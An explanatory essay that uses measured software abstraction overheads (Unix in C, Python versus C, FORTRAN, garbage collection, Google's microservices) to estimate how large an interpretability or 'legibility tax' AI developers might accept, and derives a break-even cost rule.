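# Software Abstraction Overhead and the Acceptable Legibility Tax for AI

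## What abstraction overhead and the legibility tax are, and how to compare them

Software abstraction is the practice of writing programs in a form that suits people, which often means the computer has to do more work. An abstract program may run slower, use more memory or cost more to host than one that a specialist has fitted closely to the hardware, and that difference is its abstraction overhead. For some seventy years, software buyers have mostly accepted this overhead because code that people can read is cheaper to write, check and repair.

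Hardly anyone can explain in detail how the neural networks behind current AI systems produce their outputs. Researchers have several ways of making these systems more legible, meaning easier for a person to follow and check, but these methods tend to make the systems less accurate, slower or more expensive. This loss is called the legibility tax. It is one kind of alignment tax, the general term for any performance, time or money given up to make an AI system behave as intended. If buyers have put up with slow programs for the sake of readable code, how large a legibility tax might AI developers accept?

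### Programs that people write

*Loops in Assembly*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Systems, gives a program in the language C that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The C code is close to how one would explain the task to a person: start a total at zero and a counter at one, then keep adding the counter to the total and raising the counter by one until it passes n. A compiler, the program that translates C for the processor, turns this into twenty instructions of assembly language, a notation that spells out the processor's operations one at a time. The assembly has memory addresses in place of the words "total" and "counter". The processor fetches the numbers at two addresses, adds them, stores the result, compares and jumps back. A reader can work out that this computes a sum, but only by remembering which address holds what.

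The compiled loop takes eleven instructions per iteration. A hand-written assembly loop in University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Conditionals* takes four, though it does a slightly simpler job on a different kind of processor. It needs fewer because it keeps its numbers in registers instead of memory. A compiler with optimisations switched on would close most of that gap. Some readability adds no overhead even without them, because C offers two ways to write the loop and the textbook's compiler produced the same twenty instructions from both.

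A single loop is easy to follow in any notation, but large systems are harder. The classic work on dividing them up is *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). A module is a part of a program that one person can build and study without knowing how the other parts work internally. The paper compares two ways to divide a small indexing program, which lists every rotation of every line of a text in alphabetical order. The conventional division follows the flowchart: one module reads the lines, one rotates them, one sorts them, and one prints them, and all of them work on the same tables in memory. In Parnas's division, each module hides a design decision from the others. For instance, only the line-storage module depends on how characters are stored in memory, and the other modules call it to get a given character, such as the third character of the second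 word.

Changing how the program packs its characters requires changing every module in the flowchart design but only one in Parnas's. Parnas thought the flowchart design would "only be comprehensible as a whole" and that his own would not, though he called this a subjective judgment and offered no measurement.

He acknowledged that a careless implementation of the readable design would be "much less efficient", because modules that hide their details must constantly call one another and each call takes time. He proposed a tool that would let people write the program as separate modules and then combine their code for the machine. The two designs could then even produce the same running program, since people would keep a separate form for reading. The overhead of a module boundary therefore depends on how well the tool translates the modules into running code.

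### Networks that nobody writes

That arrangement requires a readable form from which the running form is produced, and a neural network has none. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic that depends on numbers called weights or parameters, of which a large language model has billions or even trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start with random ones and have the model predict the next word across a great deal of text. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more likely. The model becomes fluent after trillions of these adjustments, without a person choosing any of the weights.

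Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) compared this process to compiling. The programmer supplies a dataset of desired behaviour and a rough skeleton of a network, and training turns them into the finished network. But someone puzzled by a compiled C program can go back to the source code, whereas the dataset records only what the network should do, not how it does it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that a food delivery app lets its user tip the driver because a human specifically programmed that in, while nobody knows at a precise level why a generative system picks one word over another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

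Researchers with access to a model can read every weight and record how every component responds, but according to Quanta, this gives them little basis for predicting its answer to a new prompt. Training also does not preserve boundaries of the kind Parnas described. Karpathy counted it as a benefit that two separately trained networks can be trained further as one and "meld into an optimal whole". Researchers have also switched off one part of a language model and found that other parts compensated for it. Developers therefore have to add legibility to a network, by building or training it differently or by making it write out reasoning that people can check.

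### Measuring the overhead

Overhead can be extra time, memory or money. The *Technical Report on C++ Performance* (2003), edited by Lois Goldthwaite for the C++ standards committee, rightly counts time and space separately, since a feature can add a lot to one and nothing to the other. Both can be converted to money using the price of a machine-hour or a gigabyte. For any of the three measures, the overhead factor k is the amount the legible version uses divided by the amount used by an opaque version that does the same job. A k of 1 means no overhead, and a k of 2 means the legible version uses twice as much, which is a tax of 100%.

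Programmers have been computing such ratios for decades. In the mid-1990s Alex Stepanov, the designer of C++'s standard library of generic components, wrote a benchmark that survives in a version by the compiler maker KAI. It repeatedly adds up the same 2,000 numbers in thirteen ways, from a bare loop to versions wrapped in several layers of abstraction. It then divides each running time by that of the bare loop and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. Stepanov called the result the "Abstraction Penalty", which would be exactly 1 with an ideal compiler.

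It can be much larger. In a 2018 MIT lecture, *Introduction and Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson timed the same three nested loops, which multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers, in different languages. Python, which is convenient and works through a program statement by statement as it runs, took 21,042 seconds, or nearly six hours. C took 1,156 seconds, so k was about 18. Java took a little over twice as long as C. Leiserson called performance "the currency of computing". He meant that it has no value in itself, and that programmers give it up for things they want more. In the 2025 edition of the lecture, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Chen (2025) lists clarity, modularity and maintainability among those things.

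The same lecture shows how much k depends on the baseline program. Reordering the three loops in C, which leaves the code exactly as readable, cut its running time from 1,156 seconds to 178. Measured against that version, Python's k rises from 18 to 118 with no change to the Python code, so an overhead factor means little unless its baseline is known. A working Python programmer would also call an already optimized library routine instead of writing these loops.

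### Turning lost performance into extra compute

A legible program normally gives the same answers as an opaque one but takes longer, whereas a legible neural network may give worse answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility tax" to mean this loss of accuracy. The broader term "alignment tax", as defined in LessWrong's reference entry *Alignment Tax*, can include developer time, extra computation and decreased performance.

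Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed a way to put these on one scale in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). Let the unaligned model score Z on some task and the aligned model score less. Then give the aligned model more computation at inference, the stage at which a trained model answers questions, until it is back at Z. If that takes T% more computation, the tax is T%. The simplest way to spend extra computation is to sample several answers and keep the best. A model that must always produce two answers to match its rival's one does twice the work, so it pays a tax of 100%, and k = 2. (The figure covers the sampling alone. Picking the better answer takes some work too.)

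Leike's other example went slightly wrong, in an instructive way. If a model needs four answers on 10% of tasks, he put the tax at 40%. A commenter on the forum post *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* pointed out that the other 90% of tasks still cost what they did before, so the total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, a tax of 30%. In general, if a share f of the work carries an overhead factor of k₁ and the rest carries none, the blended factor is

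k = 1 + f(k₁ − 1).

A very large local overhead can add little to this sum. The forum post *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes reserving very expensive, very safe AI agents for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. If these agents cost 100 times as much per action and handle 0.1% of actions, they add about 10% to the total cost. The proposal requires knowing beforehand which actions could end in catastrophe.

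A loss in performance can also be converted into training computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) looks for cases in which a smaller model with some improvement beat a larger one without it, and uses the gap in training computation to calculate what the improvement was worth. Applied in reverse, the method gives a compute multiplier, the number of times more training computation a legible model needs to match an ordinary one. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) contains an example. A sparse autoencoder is an add-on network that re-expresses a model's internal state as a combination of a few features, which people may be able to name. When such a reconstruction, with 16 million possible features, replaced part of GPT-4's internal state, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with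 10% of GPT-4's computation. That suggests a multiplier of about ten, if the ratio holds as models grow. It may not, because some training methods gain more at large scale than at small. For this reason, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain from a better method as a function of the computation available.

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) measures the tax geometrically. It treats a model's internal state as a point in a space of many dimensions, where safe behaviour corresponds to one direction and each capability to another. The tax rate is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety direction and the space that the capability directions span. At a right angle the rate is 0, and safety can improve without affecting capability. When the safety direction lies wholly inside that space the rate is 1, and any gain in safety changes capability.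 At 60 degrees the rate is 0.25, and developers who hold capability fixed can still get about 87% of the safety gain otherwise available. The rate describes how far the two aims conflict inside a model, but not how much would be lost in practice, which anyone deciding whether to accept the tax will want to know.

### The break-even rule

Let M be the machine cost of the opaque version over its life, including, for a network, both training and inference. Let H be the cost over the same period of the people who build, check and repair it, and let s be the share of H that legibility would save. The opaque version costs M + H in all. The legible version costs kM + (1 − s)H. Legibility pays when

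kM + (1 − s)H < M + H, that is, when (k − 1)M < sH.

The largest acceptable overhead factor is therefore 1 + sH/M.

The matrix program took about 5.5 more machine-hours in Python than in C. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is $11, so for a single run Python is worth using if it saves more than 11 minutes of work by a programmer paid $60 an hour. For a thousand runs, the extra machine time costs $11,000, and Python would have to save more than 180 hours. The value of k is 18 in both cases, but M grows with every use while much of H does not, so an overhead that is acceptable for an office script can be far too expensive for a service with a hundred million users.

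Two hypothetical cases show how much the limit on k can vary. If a company spends $1 million on programmers and $10,000 on machines, and readable code saves a fifth of the labour, it can accept any k up to 21. If an AI developer spends $100 million on computation and $20 million on the people who check and repair the model, and legibility saves half of their work, the limit is 1.1. Even if legibility made all those people unnecessary, the limit would rise only to 1.2. The hardest quantity in the rule to observe is s, because it depends on what repairs would have cost on a system that nobody built.

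The rule counts only what affects the buyer's finances. If an opaque system rejects loan applicants on bad grounds that a clerk would have spotted in a legible one, the applicants bear the loss. Unless a court or regulator makes the owner pay for that loss, neither M nor H includes it, and the acceptable k is lower than it would be if the applicants' losses were counted.

Lost sales have the opposite effect. If legibility makes a product slower or more expensive, customers may switch to a rival, and Leike thought even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. The rule includes the extra machine cost but not these lost sales, which can be much larger.

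The rule also assumes that both versions do the same job. Karpathy expected that in many fields the choice would be between "a 90% accurate model we understand, or 99% accurate model we don't". Leike's conversion can express the missing nine points as extra computation only if some amount of it would restore them. If no amount would, k has no value and the buyer is choosing between two different products. The difference can also favor the more tractable model. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models to follow instructions, which is a kind of alignment but not legibility, and people on average preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

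## The view that software's history supports a large tax

Leike was doubtful about even a 10% tax because companies compete. Software companies compete too, and their customers have put up with far larger overheads for decades. If software companies accepted several times the minimum machine cost to make programmers' work easier, AI developers might accept as large an overhead for models that people can follow.

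### Unix in C

Bell Laboratories' operating system Unix was first written in assembly language, and its developers rewrote it in C in the summer of 1973. A year later, Ritchie and Thompson reported in *The UNIX Time-Sharing System* that the C version was about one third larger. They considered this "quite acceptable" because the new system was "much easier to understand and to modify" and also did more.

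Memory was scarce. Ritchie and Thompson's machine had 144 kilobytes, of which Unix took 42. If the rewrite made Unix one-third larger on that machine, an assembly version would have needed about 32 kilobytes, so the rewrite took roughly 7% of the machine's memory. Ritchie and Thompson ran their own research on the system and had to maintain it, so they experienced both the drawbacks and the benefits of the rewrite.

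The motive is unusually clear here, but the overhead is small. For memory, k was about 1.33, and part of the increase came from new functions, such as keeping several programs in progress at once, so C by itself probably added less than a third. Ritchie and Thompson gave no figures for speed. Evidence that the industry accepted a k of 2 or more has to come from later software.

### Where the faster processors went

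For three decades, processors became 40 to 50% faster every year. In *Spending Moore's Dividend*, a report for Microsoft Research, Larus (2008) examined how software had used the gain and described a cycle. Faster processors let companies add features to their programs, and the larger programs needed larger teams. Those teams wanted richer languages and libraries to manage the complexity. The richer languages made programs slower, so customers wanted faster processors.

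Larus thought that nobody could have built the systems of 2008 with the handcrafted methods that suited machines with 4K of memory. On this account, a program slowed by abstraction was often the only one developers could build, which makes a large overhead much easier to accept than the ratio alone suggests.

Larus also compared two versions of "hello world", a program that only prints a greeting. He wrote one in C and the other in C#, a newer Microsoft language that manages memory for the programmer. The C# version's working set, the memory it actively used, was 4.7 to 5.2 times as large, depending on the compiler settings, a difference of a little over 5 megabytes. Most of that is presumably taken up by the same software that every C# program loads, so k would probably be lower for a program that did more. Larus did not mean the result as a criticism of C#, because that software also made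 programming faster and less error-prone.

He also cited a study by Nick Mitchell and colleagues of a sample business application from IBM. To convert one date from text to Java's own format, the application made 268 method calls, in which one piece of code runs another, and created 70 objects in memory. No programmer would write out 268 steps for this, but they accumulate when general-purpose components call other general-purpose components, which is the cost Parnas had foreseen for modules that hide their details. Larus gave no count for code written specifically for this task, so k can't be calculated here, though it seems unlikely to be small.

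Larus warned against attributing the whole slowdown to abstraction. Displaying text in a plain command window took far more computation in 2008 than on the original IBM PC. But the PC showed 25 lines of 80 characters in one colour, while the later machine drew 32-bit colour, overlapping windows and better fonts, through many more layers of software. The features needed the layers, and nobody had measured their growth separately. Successive releases of a product also differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate one cause, and Larus offered his account as hypotheses. Researchers had isolated one small overhead in Singularity, an experimental Microsoft operating system, where automatic checks for two common kinds of memory error added about 4.5% to running time.

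### The factor of 60,000

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) gives a much larger number. For the multiplication task from Leiserson's lecture, C code closely tailored to one type of processor ran 62,806 times faster than the original Python code. The paper uses this example to argue that as chips stop improving, more of the gains in speed will have to come from better software, algorithms and hardware design.

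Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives all the steps of the lecture's run, which brought the time down to 0.39 seconds. Schardl was also an author of the 2020 paper. The two runs used somewhat different steps, but both sets of gains can be sorted roughly by cause:

| Cause of the gain | Leiserson and colleagues | Schardl |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from Python to C | 47× | 18× |
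| Switching on the compiler's optimisations | not separate | 3.3× |
| Using many processor cores at once | 7.8× | 18× |
| Using memory in an order that suits the caches | 18× | 15× |
| Vector instructions | 9.3× | 3.3× |
| All together | 62,806× | 53,292× |

Caches are small, fast memories close to the processor, and a program runs faster when it reuses numbers that are still in them. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

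Only the move from Python to C is a difference between languages. A C programmer would normally have the optimisations on, and counting them as part of the language raises the lecture's figure for that move from 18 to about 60. The 2020 paper's figure, 47, falls between the two. The paper's remaining factor of about 1,300 is a difference between C programs. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to divide them up is by their logarithms, and the language then accounts for about a third of the total.

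Much of the speedup within C also leaves the program just as easy to read. Reordering the loops, turning on the optimiser and sharing the loops among the cores hardly change the program's text, and together they brought the lecture's C version down to 3.04 seconds. Reducing that to 0.39 seconds took code that is much harder to follow, because it divides the grids recursively and names particular vector instructions. So the legible C program had an overhead factor of about 8, which is considerable but far below 60,000.

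Even that figure comes from an extreme case. The task is almost entirely simple arithmetic, with little other work to dilute Python's overhead on each operation. *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), from the makers of PyPy, a faster version of Python, called it a problem "that Python is completely unsuited for" and said its results were likely to be exaggerated. Most programs spend much of their time waiting for a disk, a network or a person. Suppose the C version of a web service spent 5% of its time computing and 95% waiting for a database. If the computing took 47 times as long in Python, the whole service would take 1 + 0.05 × 46, or 3.3, times as long.

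Python can even be faster than C++ when programmers use the optimised libraries they normally choose for such work. Van Kempen, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *It's Not Easy Being Green*, found that one of these libraries, NumPy, multiplied two 10,000-by-10,000 grids 84 times faster than three plain loops in C++. NumPy passes the work to highly tuned low-level code that the Python programmer never has to read.

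### Ordinary languages and managed memory

A broader comparison shows smaller differences. Rui Pereira and colleagues timed small programs in 27 languages and found that Java took 1.89 times as long as C, Go 2.83, C# 3.14, JavaScript 6.52 and Python 71.9. Executives at several technology companies have cited the study's energy figures as a reason to change languages.

Van Kempen and colleagues reexamined this work and found that some of the gaps had little to do with language. C++ had scored 1.56, although it shares C's compiler and accepts nearly all C code. The difference came entirely from one text-searching program whose C++ version used a slower library. TypeScript had scored seven times worse than JavaScript, even though every JavaScript program is also a valid TypeScript program. In one test, the JavaScript version used 28 cores on average, while the TypeScript version used one. The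 Java figure is probably too high for programs that run a long time, because the tests were short and Java is slow to start. In one test, the first run took 2.7 times as long as the average of fifteen runs. It seems reasonable to estimate a factor of up to about 3 for languages like Java and C#, and of tens for Python doing its own arithmetic.

Programmers knew about this overhead and chose the languages anyway. Writing in 2020 for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, the computer scientist Emery Berger pointed out that JavaScript and Python had become the two most used programming languages in a large annual survey. Their designers had aimed for ease of use, with little regard for speed or memory. A whole number takes up 24 bytes in Python instead of 4 because Python stores its type and other bookkeeping information with it. Lists and similar structures can need four times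 as much memory as their C++ counterparts. Berger was complaining about this inefficiency, but his examples also show how much of it the market had tolerated.

The profession encouraged that tolerance. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018) collect maxims from the 1970s and 1980s, when programmers were moving away from planning every program around the machine. Donald Knuth called premature optimization "the root of all evil", and Michael Jackson's first rule of program optimization was "Don't do it."

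Most popular languages also use garbage collection. In C, programmers have to write code to free each piece of memory when the program has finished with it. In Java, Python or JavaScript, a garbage collector finds data the program can no longer reach and frees the space, which makes the code shorter and prevents a notorious class of errors. To estimate the overhead, Cai, Blackburn and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling the Real Cost of Production Garbage Collectors*, ran the same Java programs with different collectors. They subtracted the work that was plainly the collector's from each run's total and used the lowest remainder as an estimate of the time and cycles the program itself needed. That remainder still includes some hidden collection work, so the method understates the overhead. With a modest allowance of memory, the five collectors they studied added at least 7 to 82% to running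 time and 6 to 92% to processor cycles.

Garbage collection takes less time when a program has more memory, because the collector runs less often. *Quantifying the Performance of Garbage Collection vs. Explicit Memory Management*, a 2005 paper by Matthew Hertz and Berger, is the usual reference. According to *Optimal Heap Limits for Reducing Browser Memory Use* (2022), they found that a program needs three to five times as much memory as its live data takes up before collection time becomes negligible. Modern collectors typically use lower multiples and accept some slowdown. A program's owner can therefore trade memory for time, and Cai and colleagues note that generous hardware can hide the overhead.

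### From software to AI

Commercial software has often carried overhead factors between 2 and 10, with Python sometimes well above that. No regulator imposed this overhead. Companies and their rivals were free to use leaner methods, but mostly chose not to. These measurements cover software, not AI, but they suggest an argument. If a competitive industry routinely used twice or several times the minimum computing resources for people's convenience, then a similar overhead does not by itself make a legible AI model absurd.

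The argument rebuts only the claim that a large tax is impossible. Under the break-even rule, a k of 2 is worthwhile only if the labour savings from legibility at least equal the opaque version's machine costs, and a k of 10 only if they are at least nine times those costs. The maker of a desktop program can easily meet that condition if a large team maintains the program and customers run it on computers they already own, but an AI developer that spends far more on computation than on checking and repair cannot. Someone who expects developers to pay a large tax must therefore count other benefits, such as avoided accidents or customers who will only buy a system they can inspect, or expect computation to become much cheaper.

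Some AI researchers have argued for building systems from bounded parts, but not on the basis of software's history. Eric Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. Each would perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component, within a limited time and budget, and services would also develop new services. People could then have very capable AI without building a single general agent that pursues its own goals over long periods. Drexler expected this structure to follow naturally from how engineers develop AI and saw little extra value in a single agent, so he was not arguing for a large tax. Whether the tax would be large depends on how much a system loses when its parts stay separate. Karpathy's remark about training two networks as one suggests that it would lose something.

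The AI safety company Conjecture went further in a 2023 proposal by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour for what they called cognitive emulation. Developers would build systems that reason as people do, in steps people can follow and with limits known in advance, instead of training one network to do a task by whatever means worked. Such a system would give up whatever a network gains from methods no human would use. In chess, for example, it would have to play well for the same reasons a strong human does, while programs without that restriction have beaten every human for years. An industry that accepted this loss would be accepting a legibility tax in the full sense. The companies behind today's leading models have instead trained large general networks, so the proposal remains untested at their scale.

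### What the overhead bought

This evidence shows that people tolerated overhead, but not that they did so for the sake of legibility. Ritchie and Thompson gave two reasons for accepting a larger Unix, and one was that it did more. Larus's list of what used up the gains from faster processors includes new features, security and compatibility with old software, since Microsoft could rarely remove a feature without upsetting its users. It also includes inattention, because once a program ran acceptably on an ordinary computer, its developers had little reason to care that it used twice the resources it needed. When Leiserson asked his students what mattered more than performance in building software, the first two answers were deadlines and cost.

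Some abstractions, such as high-level languages, make a program's performance harder to understand, even though they make its purpose easier to read. Larus observed that these languages hide the machine so well that few developers can predict how fast their code will run or work out why it is slow.

A defender of the large tax could reply that most of the savings come from legibility, because teams meet deadlines and add features faster when they can follow the code. Legibility surely accounts for some of the savings, but these figures don't measure how much. Unix is the only case here in which the people who accepted an overhead gave understanding as a reason, and that overhead was at most a third.

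A programmer who chooses Python to finish sooner also gets readable code, whereas an AI developer finishes sooner by training a network instead of writing rules by hand, and gets a system that nobody can read. If software buyers were mainly paying to save labour, then the closest thing to Python in AI is the opaque network, and the buyers' example gives developers a reason to keep building it.

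## The view that only small or hidden overheads survive

The popularity of Python and Java might mean only that buyers accept overhead they barely notice. Slow languages spread once computers were cheap, and programs that needed heavy computation usually ran that part in faster code. If this explains why software companies came to tolerate large overheads, AI developers could expect customers to accept a legible model only if it cost nearly the same as an opaque one.

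### FORTRAN

FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let scientists write formulas much as they would on paper. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1978) that before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine or assembly language. Several "automatic programming" systems offered a more convenient notation, but they slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten. One at MIT accepted ordinary algebra and ran about ten times slower, partly because its designers had to fit it into a machine with 1,024 storage cells.

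Most of these systems spent most of their time in floating-point subroutines. Floating point is the computer's version of scientific notation. The machines of the day had no circuits for it, so a subroutine had to carry out each addition or multiplication in many small steps. Hand-coded programs that used floating point needed similar subroutines. These took so long that a system's inefficient handling of loops and address lookups added relatively little to the running time.

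IBM's next large computer, the 704, did floating-point arithmetic in hardware about ten times faster, which left inefficiencies, as Backus put it, "nowhere to hide". Suppose a hand-coded program spends 90 seconds on floating point and 10 on everything else, and a compiler triples the 10. The compiled program takes 120 seconds instead of 100, so k is 1.2. Once the arithmetic is ten times faster, the hand-coded program takes 19 seconds and the compiled one 39, so k is about 2 with the same compiler.

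Backus's team believed that acceptance of FORTRAN would be in serious danger if it turned any reasonable scientific program into one that ran only half as fast as a hand-coded version. They therefore treated the language as the easy part and put their effort into the compiler. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) attributes most of the compiler's complexities to the attempt to compete with hand-written programs. The project took two and a half years and 18 person-years of work.

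A factor of 2 seems a low limit, given what programmers cost. According to Backus, the programmers at a computing centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. His team expected FORTRAN to reduce coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what they had been.

These figures allow a rough calculation, which is an illustration and not one that Backus made. Let a centre spend 50 on programmers and 50 on its machine, with half of the machine's time going on debugging. FORTRAN cuts the programmers' cost to 10 and the debugging runs from 25 to 5, while the useful runs still need 25. If compiled programs take k times as long, the machine costs 30k and the centre pays 30k + 10 in all, against 100 before. It breaks even at k = 3. At k = 2 it would pay 70 and save 30% of its budget. (The simple break-even rule gives a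 limit of only 1.8, because it leaves out the machine time that easier debugging saves.)

The team's fear looks less strange when the assumptions change a little:

| Assumptions | Break-even k |
|---|---|
| Debugging takes half the machine's time; FORTRAN cuts coding and debugging to a fifth | 3 |
| Debugging takes a quarter of the machine's time instead | 2.25 |
| FORTRAN only halves coding and debugging instead | 2 |
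| Both changes | 1.7 |

Nobody could be sure of the one-fifth figure beforehand. In 1957 Backus and colleagues described a programmer who wrote a job in four hours and thought it might have taken three days to code by hand. They warned that a single example chosen by a system's own authors is seldom a good measure of the system.

A centre with only one computer also had to find the extra machine time. At k = 2, the machine's load in the first example rises from 50 to 60. A fully booked 704 had no hours left for that extra 20%, and the centre could not spend the salaries it saved on just a fifth of a second computer.

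The k of 3 is also an average over all of a centre's work, but the team worried about individual programs and wanted good results on "virtually every job". A program that took little effort to write but ran for months might have a total cost of 100, with 90 going on useful runs, 5 on debugging runs and 5 on the programmer. With FORTRAN the total would be 91k + 1, so the switch would save money only if k were below about 1.09. The program's owner would have had good reason to refuse even a 10% overhead. He might also have told others that the compiler was slow, and most programmers already believed that no machine could write efficient code.

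The fear was never tested, because the compiler turned out to be good. FORTRAN therefore shows what well-informed people expected buyers to refuse, which is weaker evidence than an actual refusal. Backus still held his opinion in 1978, when he wrote that far more powerful languages would already be in use if anyone had made them run efficiently enough. Python's later success counts against that as a general rule, but most Python programs do not use Python itself for the kind of work FORTRAN programs did on the 704.

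### The inner loop

A program's inner loop, the small part of the code it repeats most often, can account for nearly all of its running time. In his 1974 warning against premature optimization, Knuth wrote that programmers should forget about small efficiencies about 97% of the time but should not pass up their opportunities in "that critical 3%".

This works because the blended overhead is k = 1 + f(k₁ − 1). If the code outside the inner loop takes 2% of a program's time and becomes ten times slower for readability, the whole program takes 18% longer, whereas making the other 98% ten times slower would make the program take nearly ten times as long. A company can therefore write most of its code to be readable and have specialists tune the rest. In the mid-2010s, Google's engineers wrote a lot of Java, Python and Go, but C++ programs used most of the company's processor time.

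Machine learning depends on the same division of labour. Researchers write in Python but, as with NumPy, leave the arithmetic to faster code, in this case small programs called kernels that specialists have tuned for a particular graphics processor (GPU). Suppose Python needs 10 microseconds to request a multiplication that keeps the GPU busy for 1,000. The overhead is at most 1%, and often zero because Python can prepare the next request while the GPU is still working on the last one. If a faster GPU finishes in 5 microseconds, it sits idle waiting for Python, much as the inefficiency of the early compilers became obvious on the 704. Engineers then record a series of kernels and replay it without Python, or compile it into fewer, larger kernels.

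A large language model is itself mostly inner loop, because the GPU spends nearly all its time multiplying the model's internal states by its weights, and repeats this for every word or part of a word the model produces. If developers make the model legible by changing those weights or how they are combined, f is close to 1 and k₁ applies almost in full to the cost of running the model. The counterpart to Python in this comparison is the software around the model, such as the records of an agent's actions and the code that decides which files it may open. Developers can make that software very readable with little overhead, but nobody will learn from it why the model chose one action over another.

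Developers could also keep legibility out of the inner loop by running the legible model rarely. They might use it only for a few dangerous decisions, which lowers f, or study it in the laboratory while selling an opaque one. Laboratory study costs little per customer, but its findings are useful only if the opaque model works the same way.

The inner-loop account does not explain every case in software. Many busy servers run entirely in Java, including their inner loops, and cost perhaps two or three times as much to run as they would in C. Their owners seem to have decided that the savings in labour are worth it. Under the break-even rule, that choice is harder to justify for a popular AI model because the model costs so much to run.

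### What modularity costs in the cloud

Large internet companies have measured the overhead of dividing software into parts much more closely than most Java users have measured theirs. Many of these companies build their products from microservices, small programs that run separately and call one another over a network. A call inside one program takes almost no time, but for a remote call the sender has to convert its data into a string of bytes (serialization) and often compress it, and the receiver has to undo both.

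Darago, Hazelwood and colleagues (2014), in *Profiling a warehouse-scale computer*, sampled more than 20,000 Google machines over three years. They found that a handful of shared low-level tasks, which they called the "datacenter tax", could take up nearly 30% of processor cycles. If all of it were avoidable, k would be 1 / 0.7, or about 1.43.

Much of the tax has little to do with modularity, though. Zhou, Gogte and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing a Memory Allocator at Warehouse Scale*, list its parts as serialization, remote calls, compression, hashing, data movement and memory allocation. A single large program also allocates memory, copies data and computes hashes, the short codes that help it find things quickly, and it may well compress its files to save storage. Only serialization and remote calls come directly from the boundaries between programs, and Google would need some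 of those even if its engineers didn't care about modularity, because no one machine can hold an index of the web. *Efficiency in warehouse-scale computers* (2017), a Harvard thesis on the tax, describes its parts as necessary for distributed computation.

*A Cloud-Scale Characterization of Remote Procedure Calls* (Seemakhupt, Stephens and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring the overhead of the boundaries. It found that remote calls took about 7.1% of all cycles in the part of the fleet that runs Google's own products. Compression took 3.1%, networking 1.7%, serialization 1.2%, and the library that manages the calls 1.1%. Removing every remote call would save at most 7.1% of cycles, so k for processor time is no more than about 1.08. Remote calls also make users wait a little longer. Queues, networks and call handling made up 2% of the time a call took on average, but most of the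 time in the slowest calls.

Google's services are fairly large, and finer divisions can add more overhead. *Accelerometer*, a study of Facebook's seven leading microservices, reports that some spent as little as 18% of their cycles on their core work. Counting all the other cycles as overhead would give a k of 5.6, but this greatly overestimates the overhead of modularity, because those cycles include reading data and keeping logs, which a single program would also have to do.

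At this scale even tiny savings are worth an engineer's time. According to Google Research's page on the engineer Svilen Kanev, one redesign of Google's memory allocator raised throughput across the fleet by 1.4% and cut memory use by 3.4%, and a single percent means significant savings in server costs. Engineers who work that hard for 1.4% would notice a k of 2 in the same code. They might still accept it if it saved enough labour, but somebody would have to justify it.

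The largest published figures for the cost of boundaries come from a prototype at Google. Ghemawat, Grandl and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modern Development of Cloud Applications*, took a demonstration online shop made of eleven microservices and rewrote it as one program with eleven components. Their software, Service Weaver, decides when the program runs which components should share a machine. They sent each version 10,000 requests a second:

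| Version | Processor cores | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven services with standard tools | 78 | 5.47 ms |
| Eleven separate components with leaner messages | 28 | 2.66 ms |
| Eleven components in one process | 9 | 0.38 ms |

The abstract's claims of up to 9 times lower cost and up to 15 times lower latency come from comparing the top row with the bottom row. More efficient messages account for a good part of the difference. The prototype's components always ran the same version of the program and so agreed on the message format, which let them leave out labels that ordinary services include. Putting everything in one process then cut the number of cores from 28 to 9, a factor of about 3, and the response time by a factor of 7.

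The programmers' boundaries were the same in the second and third versions, so the code was equally modular in both. Ghemawat and colleagues argue that microservices wrongly join two decisions, how to divide the code for people and how to divide it among machines. Dividing it among machines caused most of the overhead in this example. The example favours their argument, because a demonstration shop does little computing between calls. The 7.1% at Google suggests that merging programs there would save far less.

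Developers also had reasons besides readability for dividing their programs. An internal survey by Ghemawat and colleagues found four usual reasons: to give each part the machines it needs, to contain crashes, to keep the boundaries clear and to release parts at different times. Splitting a program can even make it harder to understand, because several versions of each service may be running at once. They cite a study of more than 100 catastrophic failures, two-thirds of which came from interactions between versions.

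### Going back to one program

Some companies have reversed the split. A team at Amazon Prime Video built a system to check live streams for faults. It used many small cloud functions, a service to coordinate them and another to store the data they passed along. In 2023 the team moved the detectors into a single process and cut the system's infrastructure cost by over 90%, as Nuthalapati (2026) recounts in *Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures*. That makes k more than 10. The first version also could not scale beyond about 5% of the expected load, according to the engineer Marcin Kolny, quoted in The Stack's *Amazon Prime Video team throws AWS Serverless under a bus*.

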